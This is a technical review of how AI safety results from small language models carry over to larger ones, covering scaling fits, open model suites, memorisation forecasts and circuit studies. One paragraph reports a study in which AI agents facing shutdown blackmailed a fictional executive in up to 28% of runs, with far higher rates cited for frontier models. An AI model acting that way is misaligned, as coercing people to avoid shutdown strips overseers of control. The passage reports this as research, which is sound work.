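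The boundary was fitted on older models and checked on newer ones. For four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Maths was the clear exception. For models with 13B parameters, the estimated boundary on hard maths rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest, while on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast for maths based only on compute would have been badly wrong within a few years. These tests compared old and new models over the same range of compute, so they show how long a boundary stays accurate but provide little evidence about whether it extends to larger models.

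### Family differences that look like size differences

Anyone who compares released models risks mistaking the effect of a developer's recipe for the effect of size. In an invented example, one family has models of 1B and 3B parameters that both misbehave in 10% of tests, and another has models of 30B and 70B that both misbehave in 30%. Size has no effect within either family, but a line fitted to all four points rises by about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters.

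A small undated study, *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, shows how large the differences between model families can be. It ran seven open models through a scenario in which an AI agent at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down. Gemma 3 12B tried to blackmail the executive in 28% of runs and Ministral 8B in 18%, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 3%. In an earlier study by Lynch and colleagues, frontier models did so in 80 to 96% of runs.

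The study concludes that family matters and size doesn't, but its results support the claim about family better than the claim about size. The 8B Llama model never resorted to blackmail, so the rate rose by three points with size in the one family where the reported results allow a comparison. Two models and such a small difference can't settle whether size matters. The study attributes the differences between families to the strength of their developers' safety training, which is plausible, but the families also differ in pretraining data and design.

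The usual statistical remedy is to give each family its own starting level and estimate the effect of size only from differences within families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this for hundreds of models on a public leaderboard, estimating an effect of size and training data that is shared across families. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) instead fits a separate line for each family. It studies probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. In families with three or more sizes, no model's error on the truth task was more than 0.018 from its family's line. The lines describe only base models because the study included too few post-trained models to fit lines for them.

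Fitting a separate line to each model family requires several sizes per family, and many families have only two or three. Separate lines also don't remove every confound. Developers may use different recipes for different sizes within a family, and larger publicly released models have often trained on more tokens. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) found that, because of this correlation, a fit can attribute more of the effect to parameters and less to data, or the reverse, almost freely. It treats its own estimates about training data as associations rather than causes.

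## Using open model suites with shared data and checkpoints

All the models in a suite share one training recipe, which removes much of the confounding between model family and size. Researchers who use a suite for a size sweep are limited to the sizes, training text and token counts that its developers chose.

### What a suite holds fixed

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) sets three requirements for a model suite meant for scientific work. The models and their training data must be public. Models of every size must train on the same data in the same order, and each checkpoint must match a known point in that data. The design must also stay consistent across sizes that span several powers of ten. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia suite that year, and according to the paper, no earlier suite met all three requirements.

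With the data fixed, a difference between a 1B and a 12B model can't come from different training text. Ordinary model families often lack this control. *Olmicro* (Park, 2026) notes that the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models learned partly from the outputs of larger "teacher" models, a process called distillation, so a gap between two sizes in those families partly reflects the teacher.

With checkpoints from every size, a researcher can test whether a behaviour appeared at the same point in each model's training. If the data order is public too, they can look up the text the model trained on just before the change.

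Testing existing checkpoints takes little compute. Running 154 checkpoints of a 1B model on a million tokens each takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP, about 0.25% of the compute for training a 1B model at 20 tokens per parameter. Storage can be a bigger problem. At two bytes per parameter, those checkpoints fill about 300 GB, and 154 checkpoints of a 12B model would fill 3.7 TB.

### Pythia

Pythia has eight main sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. EleutherAI also provides 14M and 31M models. Each model trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, or 300 billion tokens. The models processed the data in the same order, so by step 50,000 the 70M and 12B models had trained on exactly the same 105 billion tokens.

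Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. EleutherAI also trained the eight main sizes on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That copy has only 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it about one and a half times. Removing the duplicates did not clearly improve results on standard tests.

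The parameter counts in the model names include the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into internal values and back. Embeddings make up nearly three quarters of the 70M model, which has only 18.9 million non-embedding parameters, compared with 11.3 billion in the 12B model. From the smallest of the main sizes to the largest, the total count grows about 170-fold and the non-embedding count about 600-fold. A slope per tenfold increase in size is therefore a fifth smaller when calculated with the non-embedding count, which Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses.

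A case study in the Pythia paper shows why both the sizes and the checkpoints matter. It tested whether a model answers questions better when the relevant terms appear more often in its training data. In models of 2.8B parameters and above, this correlation appeared only after step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, and it was largely absent from the smaller models. A researcher who studied only the 1.4B model, or only checkpoints from the first third of training, would probably have concluded that frequency hardly matters.

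Another case study repeated the last 7% or 21% of training from a late checkpoint, with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. This lowered a measure of gender bias. Repeating the last 7% for the 1.4B model would take about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or two to ten days on a machine with four A100s. A researcher can therefore test a change to pretraining data without repeating the first 93% of the run. Other groups have used the checkpoints to track how circuits, the small parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, form during training.

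### Ten seeds instead of one

The original suite has a single run per size, so part of any difference between two sizes could be due to chance. PolyPythias adds nine more runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), for a total of ten seeds per size and about 7,000 additional checkpoints.

Training was mostly stable. van der Wal and colleagues used probes to measure how much grammatical and other linguistic information the models' internal activity contained. The scores followed nearly the same path over training at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99. This is encouraging for studying when learning happens in small models, although the sizes cover only a 30-fold range.

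Individual answers varied more across seeds than average scores did. On two science tests, models of the same size but different seeds agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers. If chance agreement on a four-option test is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give different answers to about 38% of the questions, even if their accuracy is almost the same. Researchers therefore need several seeds to establish which questions a model of a given size gets wrong, even when one seed is enough to estimate its average score.

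Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, went badly wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them by looking for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, using only tasks on which every size beat chance. These two were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. Since there were ten 410M runs, someone who trained one 410M model by this recipe would have had roughly a one in five chance of a bad run, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

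A bad run at the top of a sweep is especially harmful because the largest model strongly influences the slope. If a sweep from 14M to 410M used seed 4 for the 410M model, scale would seem to help less than it does, and the other four results would not reveal the mistake.

The parameters of the two bad runs became unusual long before their scores fell. van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the size and spread of its weights, then sorted the checkpoints into five typical states. A classification learned from the 31M models also picked out the bad 410M runs. It has limited use as an early warning because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, and it was tested on ten runs, two of which were extreme. For now, checking the loss curve for spikes is simpler.

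### The OLMo line

Pythia's recipe is from 2023. The OLMo models from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, follow current practice more closely, and Ai2 releases their data, code and checkpoints. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first two, a 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 7B model trained on 2.46 trillion. According to Ai2's *Open Language Model*, each came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps.

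Ai2 released OLMo 2 in 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B sizes. *OLMo 2* reports training on up to 5 trillion tokens for the 7B and 13B models and up to 6 trillion for the 32B. Training starts with mostly web text and ends with a smaller amount of high-quality text. Ai2 then post-trained the models to follow instructions. For the 1B model, it also released checkpoints from every 20 steps of reinforcement learning, according to a copy of the model card on FriendliAI. Safety researchers can use these checkpoints, which have no equivalent in Pythia, to see how a behaviour changes during reinforcement learning.

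Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 with 7B and 32B models. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the team, calls the 32B the first fully open reasoning model of its size or larger. Olmo 3's pretraining has three stages: the main run, a "mid-training" stage on selected data, and a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. Ai2 released checkpoints from each stage. In December, it released Olmo 3.1, with improved 32B versions for reasoning and for chat.

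The Olmo 3 release was complete enough for outsiders to repeat the training. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google retrained the 7B model through the first two stages, using different chips and software, and matched the original on held-out measures. Few academic groups could afford this, but it is good evidence that the published recipe produces the published model.

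Olmo 3 is a poor choice for a size sweep. It has only two sizes, too few to show whether a trend is linear, and it lacks the closely spaced checkpoints that Pythia has from the start of training. Olmo Hybrid, released in March 2026, is a single 7B model that combines the transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. Ai2 (2026) presents it as a controlled comparison with Olmo 3 7B. But Ai2 also mentions an improved data mix in its newsletter, so anyone comparing the two models should check how much of the difference comes from the data.

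The newest release, Olmicro, is again a suite of small models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes five models of 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across the suite. The models use a hybrid design like Olmo Hybrid's and accept texts of up to 64,000 tokens, compared with 2,048 for Pythia. Pretraining ranges from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. Every model then trains on another 100 billion tokens in mid-training and 100 billion more in the long-text stage.

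Park explains that the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each stage and that the next stage starts with a fresh optimiser. This is convenient for experiments because the model at the end of pretraining is a finished model, and a researcher can start a new mid-training run from any pretraining checkpoint.

Ai2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller models' average benchmark scores and predicted the 2.7B model's score to within 0.3 points. This is a short extrapolation, since the 2.7B model took only about 3.6 times the compute of the next largest, but it suggests that the 2.7B model was not badly trained.

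Ai2 also reports that post-training improved maths performance in even its smallest models. Unfortunately for safety research, the release contains only the base models, not the post-trained versions or the code for making them.

Ai2 (2025) reports that the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA jointly awarded $152 million to an open-model project for science led by Ai2's Noah Smith.

### Delphi and the choice of suite

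The Delphi ladder (2026) comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in the open and used the ladder's smaller training runs to forecast the largest. Delphi's smallest and largest compute budgets would be enough to train models of about 160M and 29B parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The budgets span a more than 30,000-fold range, compared with about 170-fold for Pythia's main sizes and about 80-fold for Olmicro. This range makes Delphi the natural choice for testing an extrapolation method, but Pythia is better for questions about particular training text.

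| Suite | Sizes | Training | Main strength | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Ten, 14M to 12B | 300 billion tokens, one stage | Same data order and 154 checkpoints at every size | Old recipe, no post-training |
| PolyPythias | Five, 14M to 410M | 300 billion tokens, one stage | Ten seeds per size | Near chance on harder tasks |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B and 7B | 2 to 2.5 trillion tokens | Over 500 checkpoints per model | Two sizes |
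| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B | Up to 6 trillion tokens, then post-training | Reinforcement-learning checkpoints at 1B | Gaps early in training |
| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | Three stages, then post-training | Recent recipe that outsiders have reproduced | Two sizes, no dense early checkpoints |
| Olmo Hybrid | 7B | 6 trillion tokens, then post-training | Comparison of architectures with Olmo 3 | One size |
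| Olmicro | Five, 275M to 2.7B | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion tokens, three stages | Recent recipe and 1,707 checkpoints | Base models only |
| Delphi | A ladder from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP | Set by the compute budget | Widest range of compute | Near zero on school maths below about 10^22 FLOP |

### Forecasting what a large model will memorise

Before a large training run, a developer may want to know which passages the model will memorise, since some could contain private information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues used Pythia to test whether smaller models or early checkpoints could predict this. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and had it generate the next 32, choosing the most likely token each time. The passage counted as memorised if the generated tokens matched the original exactly.

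Each smaller model's list of memorised passages then served as a forecast for the 12B model. Precision is the share of listed passages that the 12B model also memorised, and recall is the share of the 12B model's memorised passages that were on the list. Recall matters more for privacy, because each memorised passage missing from the list is one the 12B model could leak without warning.

| Source of the forecast | Share of the 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall |
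|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410M model | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B model, middle checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B model, late checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the 12B model memorised 1,000 private passages, predictions based on the 70M model would have identified about 197 of them. Training the 6.9B model takes more than half the compute of the 12B run, and predictions based on it would still miss one in five passages. Biderman and colleagues advise against relying on smaller models to predict what a larger one will memorise, and early checkpoints are no better.

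The 70M model fails because it memorises too little, although the 12B model also memorises nearly everything on its list. Dividing recall by precision gives the length of the 70M model's list relative to the 12B model's, which is 0.21. Recall therefore couldn't have exceeded 0.21 even if every item on the smaller model's list had been correct, and the actual figure was 0.197. Requiring an exact match hides whatever the small model has partly learned, much as accuracy can hide progress on a hard test. A forecast based on partial matches might do better, but the study didn't test one on this task.

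For a budget above roughly a tenth of the full run's compute, the best forecast came from the smallest model that could use the whole budget without training on more tokens than the full run. The paper suggests putting the sensitive passages early in that model's data, so that even a short run includes them. An earlier draft overstated the checkpoints' recall because of an analysis error, so older citations may be too optimistic.

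### Where suites mislead

Pythia's equal token counts make the memorisation study possible, because every model has trained on every passage. They also distort comparisons between model sizes, because the 70M model trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model on 25. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 in every size they tested except 410M, and that the smallest models dropped most. Comparing final checkpoints can therefore make the benefit of size look larger than it is.

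Choosing an earlier checkpoint for each smaller model would give all the models the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but the checkpoints would come from different stages of the learning-rate schedule. The 70M model reaches 20 tokens per parameter at about step 670, while its learning rate is still rising, as it does until step 1,430. The 12B model reaches the same ratio at about step 114,000, when most of its learning-rate decay is over.

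Olmicro instead uses 2,000 pretraining tokens per non-embedding parameter at every size, about a hundred times the usual ratio. Its largest model therefore trains on twelve times as much text as its smallest, and may recall a fact only because that fact never appeared in the smaller model's data. The later training stages use a fixed 200 billion tokens, which make up 32% of all training for the 275M model but under 4% for the 2.7B model. The checkpoints from the end of pretraining are therefore safer than the final models for measuring how results change with model size.

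A null result from models trained with an old recipe shows less, because the models may be too weak for the task. Park reports that even Pythia 12B scores at chance on the broad exam questions of MMLU and below 5% on GSM8K's school maths. Pythia is still a good choice for studying memorisation or the order in which models learn grammar, because it is capable enough for those topics.

Missing early checkpoints can change a conclusion as well as make it less precise. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) broke down the last layer of Pythia models into patterns shared by many tokens and recorded when each pattern grew or faded. In the 1B model, 24% of the patterns peaked early and then decayed. Without the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%.

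Ai2 has partly filled this kind of gap for OLMo 2 1B by rerunning the start of training and releasing a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, under the name *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. Training on many chips is never exactly repeatable, so these checkpoints differ slightly from those of the original run. A researcher should compare the checkpoints that the two series share before combining them.

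An early checkpoint's answers can also understate what it has learned. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, He and colleagues could use a probe to read from the internal activity, almost without error, whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance, because its last layer had developed less than the rest of the network. Researchers who use a model's answers to determine when an ability appears should therefore also use a probe, at least in the first few percent of training.

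Every model in a suite shares its tokenizer, data and design, so a quirk of the recipe can appear at all sizes and look like a general law. In He and colleagues' study, nearly all the last-layer patterns in Pythia 6.9B persisted through training, while most of those in OLMo 2 7B emerged late. The memorisation forecasts held up on the deduplicated Pythia models, but no other suite at the time had what the test required. Olmicro now makes many questions easier to check on a second suite, because three of its sizes (450M, 1.4B and 2.7B) have close counterparts in Pythia. The two suites have very different designs and data, so a trend that appears in both is much less likely to come from a quirk of either recipe.

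## When a known mechanism justifies trusting a small-model result

A trend measured on a model suite covers only the sizes in the suite. A researcher who knows what causes a result can sometimes extend it to models too large for them to train, because a cause that doesn't depend on size should have the same effect in those models. This argument has four premises that each need their own evidence, though researchers often leave the last one unstated.

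| Premise | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| A particular mechanism causes the result in small models | The result disappears when the researcher removes the mechanism |
| The conditions for the mechanism don't include size, above some minimum | An account of how the mechanism works that correctly predicts when it forms |
| The large model meets those conditions | Facts about its design and training, or signs of the mechanism inside it |
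| Nothing in the large model replaces or overrides the mechanism | The same removal experiment on larger models |

If all four hold, the result should appear in the large model. A flat trend alone establishes none of them. Without a mechanism, for example, nobody can say what would end the flat poisoning trend that Souly and colleagues found. Finding a concept as a direction in a large model's activations is also incomplete evidence, since it doesn't show what the model does with it.

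### Induction heads

The best-studied example is the induction head. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. It completes A B … A with B whatever A and B are, so it works even on repeated sequences of random tokens.

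This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, adds to each position information about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" carries a record that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies "Dursley" from it. The induction head needs the earlier head's output, so an ordinary one-layer model can't do this, however many parameters it has. Every large transformer has enough layers.

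*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The paper measures this ability as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage, in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. The drop then stayed near 0.4 in these models, regardless of size.

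To test the explanation, they changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to look by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the keys of neighbouring tokens:

new key at position j = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. A single head can then find a token by what came before it, without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning and deeper models developed it sooner. The account had predicted when the mechanism would form, which is good evidence that the account is right about the conditions the mechanism needs.

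The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning comes from small models. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time in models of up to six layers, and in those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no removal experiments for the full-scale models and only about 15 training checkpoints for each. They argued that because large and small models looked alike on every measurement, the simplest explanation was a shared mechanism. They said this argument would most plausibly fail because larger models have more heads, and other mechanisms that combine heads across layers might form at the same time as induction heads and matter more.

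### Testing whether circuits survive a change of size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, made an early test of this kind of continuity. They looked for circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, and also measured the behaviour of the 6.9B and 12B models. They chose four simple tasks:

- naming the person who receives something, as in "John and Mary went out, and John gave a drink to"
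- choosing a pronoun that fits a name
- completing a date range with a year later than its start
- making a verb agree with its subject.

To test a candidate circuit, the researchers ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced the activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered prompt, such as one with the names swapped. For each task, they chose the smallest circuit they could find that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

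The parts of the circuits appeared at similar token counts across model sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, in line with the earlier study. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion. All Pythia models share their data order and batch size, so the timing could depend on the number of steps or the particular text rather than the token count. Pythia's learning rate also stops rising during this period, at about 3 billion tokens. This overlap is less worrying because Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in settings that could explain the timing in their own models.

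The individual heads were surprisingly unstable. In the 160M model, one name-mover head took up its role after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" also lost its function, just as another head took over. Performance barely changed. For the task with two names, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the computation relied on the expected type of head. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that make the final choice, and they didn't shift dramatically as individual heads changed roles. The same algorithm appeared in models from 160M to 2.8B, except that the 160M circuit lacked one type of head.

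Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. A researcher can therefore reasonably carry over a description of the steps in a computation to a larger model, but not a list of the attention heads that perform them.

A more demanding test is predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learned a mapping between the components of two models on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. From Llama-3 1B to 3B, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 on a measure of how well they preserve the model's behaviour, against 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model and 0.25 for a random mapping. Some of that success didn't come from the small model's circuit. On an easy science test,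 the mapping scored 0.47, but it still scored 0.40 when its input from the small model was scrambled. Transfer was weaker between models further apart in size and much poorer in the Qwen-2.5 family. Learning the mapping requires access to the larger model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

### What makes two circuits the same

Two models can share an algorithm while using different heads in different places, so a claim that they have "the same circuit" is ambiguous. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five meanings:

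| Sense | What the two circuits share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Their parts do the same job |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | Their parts interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | They correspond to the same region or structure in the space of weights |

Trott thinks a shared function is probably the only strict requirement, with agreement in other senses adding confidence. Olsson and colleagues, for example, saw evidence that GPT-2 sometimes produces the same induction behaviour in another way, where the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head looks at the token after it. A prediction about copying would hold for both versions, but a method that interferes with the previous-token head might work on only one.

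Trott tested two of the five senses on 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token. The test used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M) and 16 checkpoints per model. Trott calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token in a set of English stories.

Timing was very consistent. Strong 1-back attention appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variation. Paths over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent. Even among the 14M models, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

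Larger models still developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks. A mechanism can therefore exist at every size while its strength changes with size, so predicting its strength still requires a sweep across model sizes. The study measured only where heads attend, so it gives evidence of when the mechanism forms but not of what it causes.

Circuits match less closely between model families. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found dedicated circuits for the same concepts in two code models, but the circuits were in different locations and built up differently over layers. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits for combined tasks in three designs of about 1B parameters, although induction and previous-token heads formed in the first 0.3 to 2% of training in all three. The paper warns that if such differences persist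 at 70B and above, a circuit found in Llama wouldn't transfer to Claude or GPT-4.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) attributes much of the difference to attention design. Disabling 80% of the induction ability required removing 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but only two to six in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. The two families also differ in training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the cause remains uncertain.

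Within Qwen2.5, the main site for recalling facts appeared to shift to the first layer between the 0.5B and 1.5B models. Removing all the attention heads in that layer cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model and by more than 90% in the two larger ones. This shift would be a serious problem for anyone extrapolating from the smallest model. But the same layer also mattered most for the two-name task in the larger models, so removing it may impair those models on any task. Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia 160M, where Tigges and colleagues did find induction heads, so the details need replication.

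### Theories that state the role of size

Mathematics can sometimes show directly whether size matters. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If the curvature s is larger than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the factor 1 − ηs is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. In experiments, the largest curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there because the oscillations push the model towards flatter regions. For a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200, however many parameters the model has.

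*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses this result, among many others, to argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics. The law doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it describes plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once. Developers train language models on small batches with more complicated optimisers, so a frontier model doesn't meet the law's conditions as stated.

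Other results include model size explicitly. The μP rules for transferring learning rates, for example, take the form η = η₀ × width^c. Mathematical theory gives the exponent c, and experiments on narrow models give the constant η₀. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works at practical widths. Kosson and colleagues' results on μP show why such a formula needs to be tested even after it has been derived.

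Infinite width is useful because the behaviour of individual neurons averages out, but the outcome depends on how the network's output shrinks as it gets wider. Dividing the output by the square root of the width makes the network "lazy", so its internal features hardly change during training, while dividing by the width itself makes it "rich", so it learns new features. Finite networks show the same contrast. In an example Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 neurons learned features when its output was multiplied by 0.1 but was lazy when the multiplier was 30. A small lazy network would be a poor guide to a large rich one, so a researcher should check that both networks are lazy or both are rich before comparing sizes.

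Many theorists assume that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, as a grid of points approximates a smooth curve. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If it holds, differences between small and large models are errors that shrink with size, which would give small-scale research a firm basis. Nobody has proved the hypothesis or stated it precisely. Finding a benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way would refute it.

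It is also unclear which infinite limit matters. As a transformer gets deeper, dividing each layer's contribution by the depth leads to a qualitatively different solution than dividing it by the square root of the depth. If width grows while the dataset stays fixed, the model can fit its data perfectly, and the theory no longer reproduces the observed scaling laws.

For now, this theory is more useful for choosing training settings than for predicting whether a model will deceive its users. Simon and colleagues consider learning mechanics too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they hope to combine it with research on circuits.

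### When larger models work differently

The tasks in circuit studies may make mechanisms look more universal than they are. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models could learn, and all but the weakest model ended up performing about equally well. Such tasks probably have few good solutions. Tigges and colleagues point out that harder tasks allow a greater variety of algorithms. The behaviours that most worry safety researchers, such as planning around an overseer, are much harder than choosing between two names.

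A model can also be too small to have the mechanism at all. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Early attention heads push the output towards B by repeating the first premise. A later head suppresses B because it occurs twice, and other heads carry C to the output. The researchers found a compatible pattern in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, but only erratic activity in Pythia 70M and 160M. Qwen2.5 used a variant that suppresses B at a different position in the text. Including the two smallest Pythia models in a sweep would have made the mechanism look unreliable because those models lack it.

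Having the circuit didn't guarantee the behaviour either. Pythia 1B answered only 30% of syllogisms written with letters correctly, while the smaller Pythia 410M answered 99% correctly. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuit's heads alone were enough for syllogisms with letters or true premises, but not for those with false premises such as "All people are blond". Kim and colleagues attribute this to interference from heads that carry knowledge about the world. They hypothesise that the interference grows with model size, since GPT-2 XL did worse with letters and better with words.

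Induction heads are the clearest case of a mechanism losing its importance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models from 70M to 7B parameters. A function-vector head produces a compact signal for a task, such as giving a country's capital. Adding that signal to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that some of these heads behave like induction heads on ordinary examples but not on random repeated tokens.

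The two types overlap, which had confounded earlier removal experiments. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while leaving the strongest 2% of function-vector heads in place, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy, which is how well the model handled a new case after ten examples in the prompt. In the 70M model, removing either type had similar effects. Above 1B parameters, removing pure induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it sharply. Someone who had studied only the 70M model would have greatly overestimated the role of induction heads in larger ones.

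Training length also matters. In Pythia, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens. A 1B-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter sees only 20 billion. If the timing is similar in other models, many academic training runs end before function-vector heads, the dominant mechanism in few-shot learning, have formed.

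### Answering the objections

These results narrow the scale-independence argument without refuting it. In models above 345M parameters, removing induction heads still worsened Olsson and colleagues' original measure, the fall in loss over a passage, more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank with size. Much of the apparent contradiction came from using "in-context learning" for both that measure and few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished the two and warned that other mechanisms might matter more in larger models.

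An academic group can also check for a competing mechanism with little compute. Yin and Steinhardt tested each removal on 1,900 prompts. If a prompt averages 200 tokens, one such test on a 6.9B model takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for training a 1B model. The group can therefore test models much larger than any it could train, though not closed frontier models.

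Post-training could still change the mechanism. Kim and colleagues found almost identical activity in GPT-2 Medium before and after fine-tuning on argumentative texts, which is mildly reassuring. But that fine-tuning was much less extensive than the reinforcement learning frontier models now go through.

Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon find the circuits in every new model, researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike, and in what sense, to interpret the results. Outsiders also have a practical reason to generalise from one model to another, because they can't run such tools on a model whose weights a company keeps private.

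A single average circuit can conceal several mechanisms even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped examples by the components they relied on. In one case in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for problems with three operands also handled those with two, but the two-operand circuit didn't handle three. A researcher who relies on a mechanism should therefore make these checks:

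1. Measure the behaviour of interest directly, and see whether a second reasonable measure gives the same answer.
2. Remove the mechanism at every size that can do the task, with the removal of random components as a control and any overlapping mechanism left intact.
3. State the minimum size and amount of training the mechanism needs, and test a prediction about when it will form.
4. Analyse different types of example separately before averaging them.
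5. Repeat the removal in a second model family and in the largest open-weight model the budget allows.

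## Fine-tuning large open-weight models on a small budget

A group with enough compute to remove attention heads from a large open-weight model usually has enough to fine-tune it briefly too. By the 6pd formula, fine-tuning a 70B model on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute needed to pretrain a 1B model on 20 tokens per parameter. Pretraining the 70B model at the same ratio would take 140,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning it.

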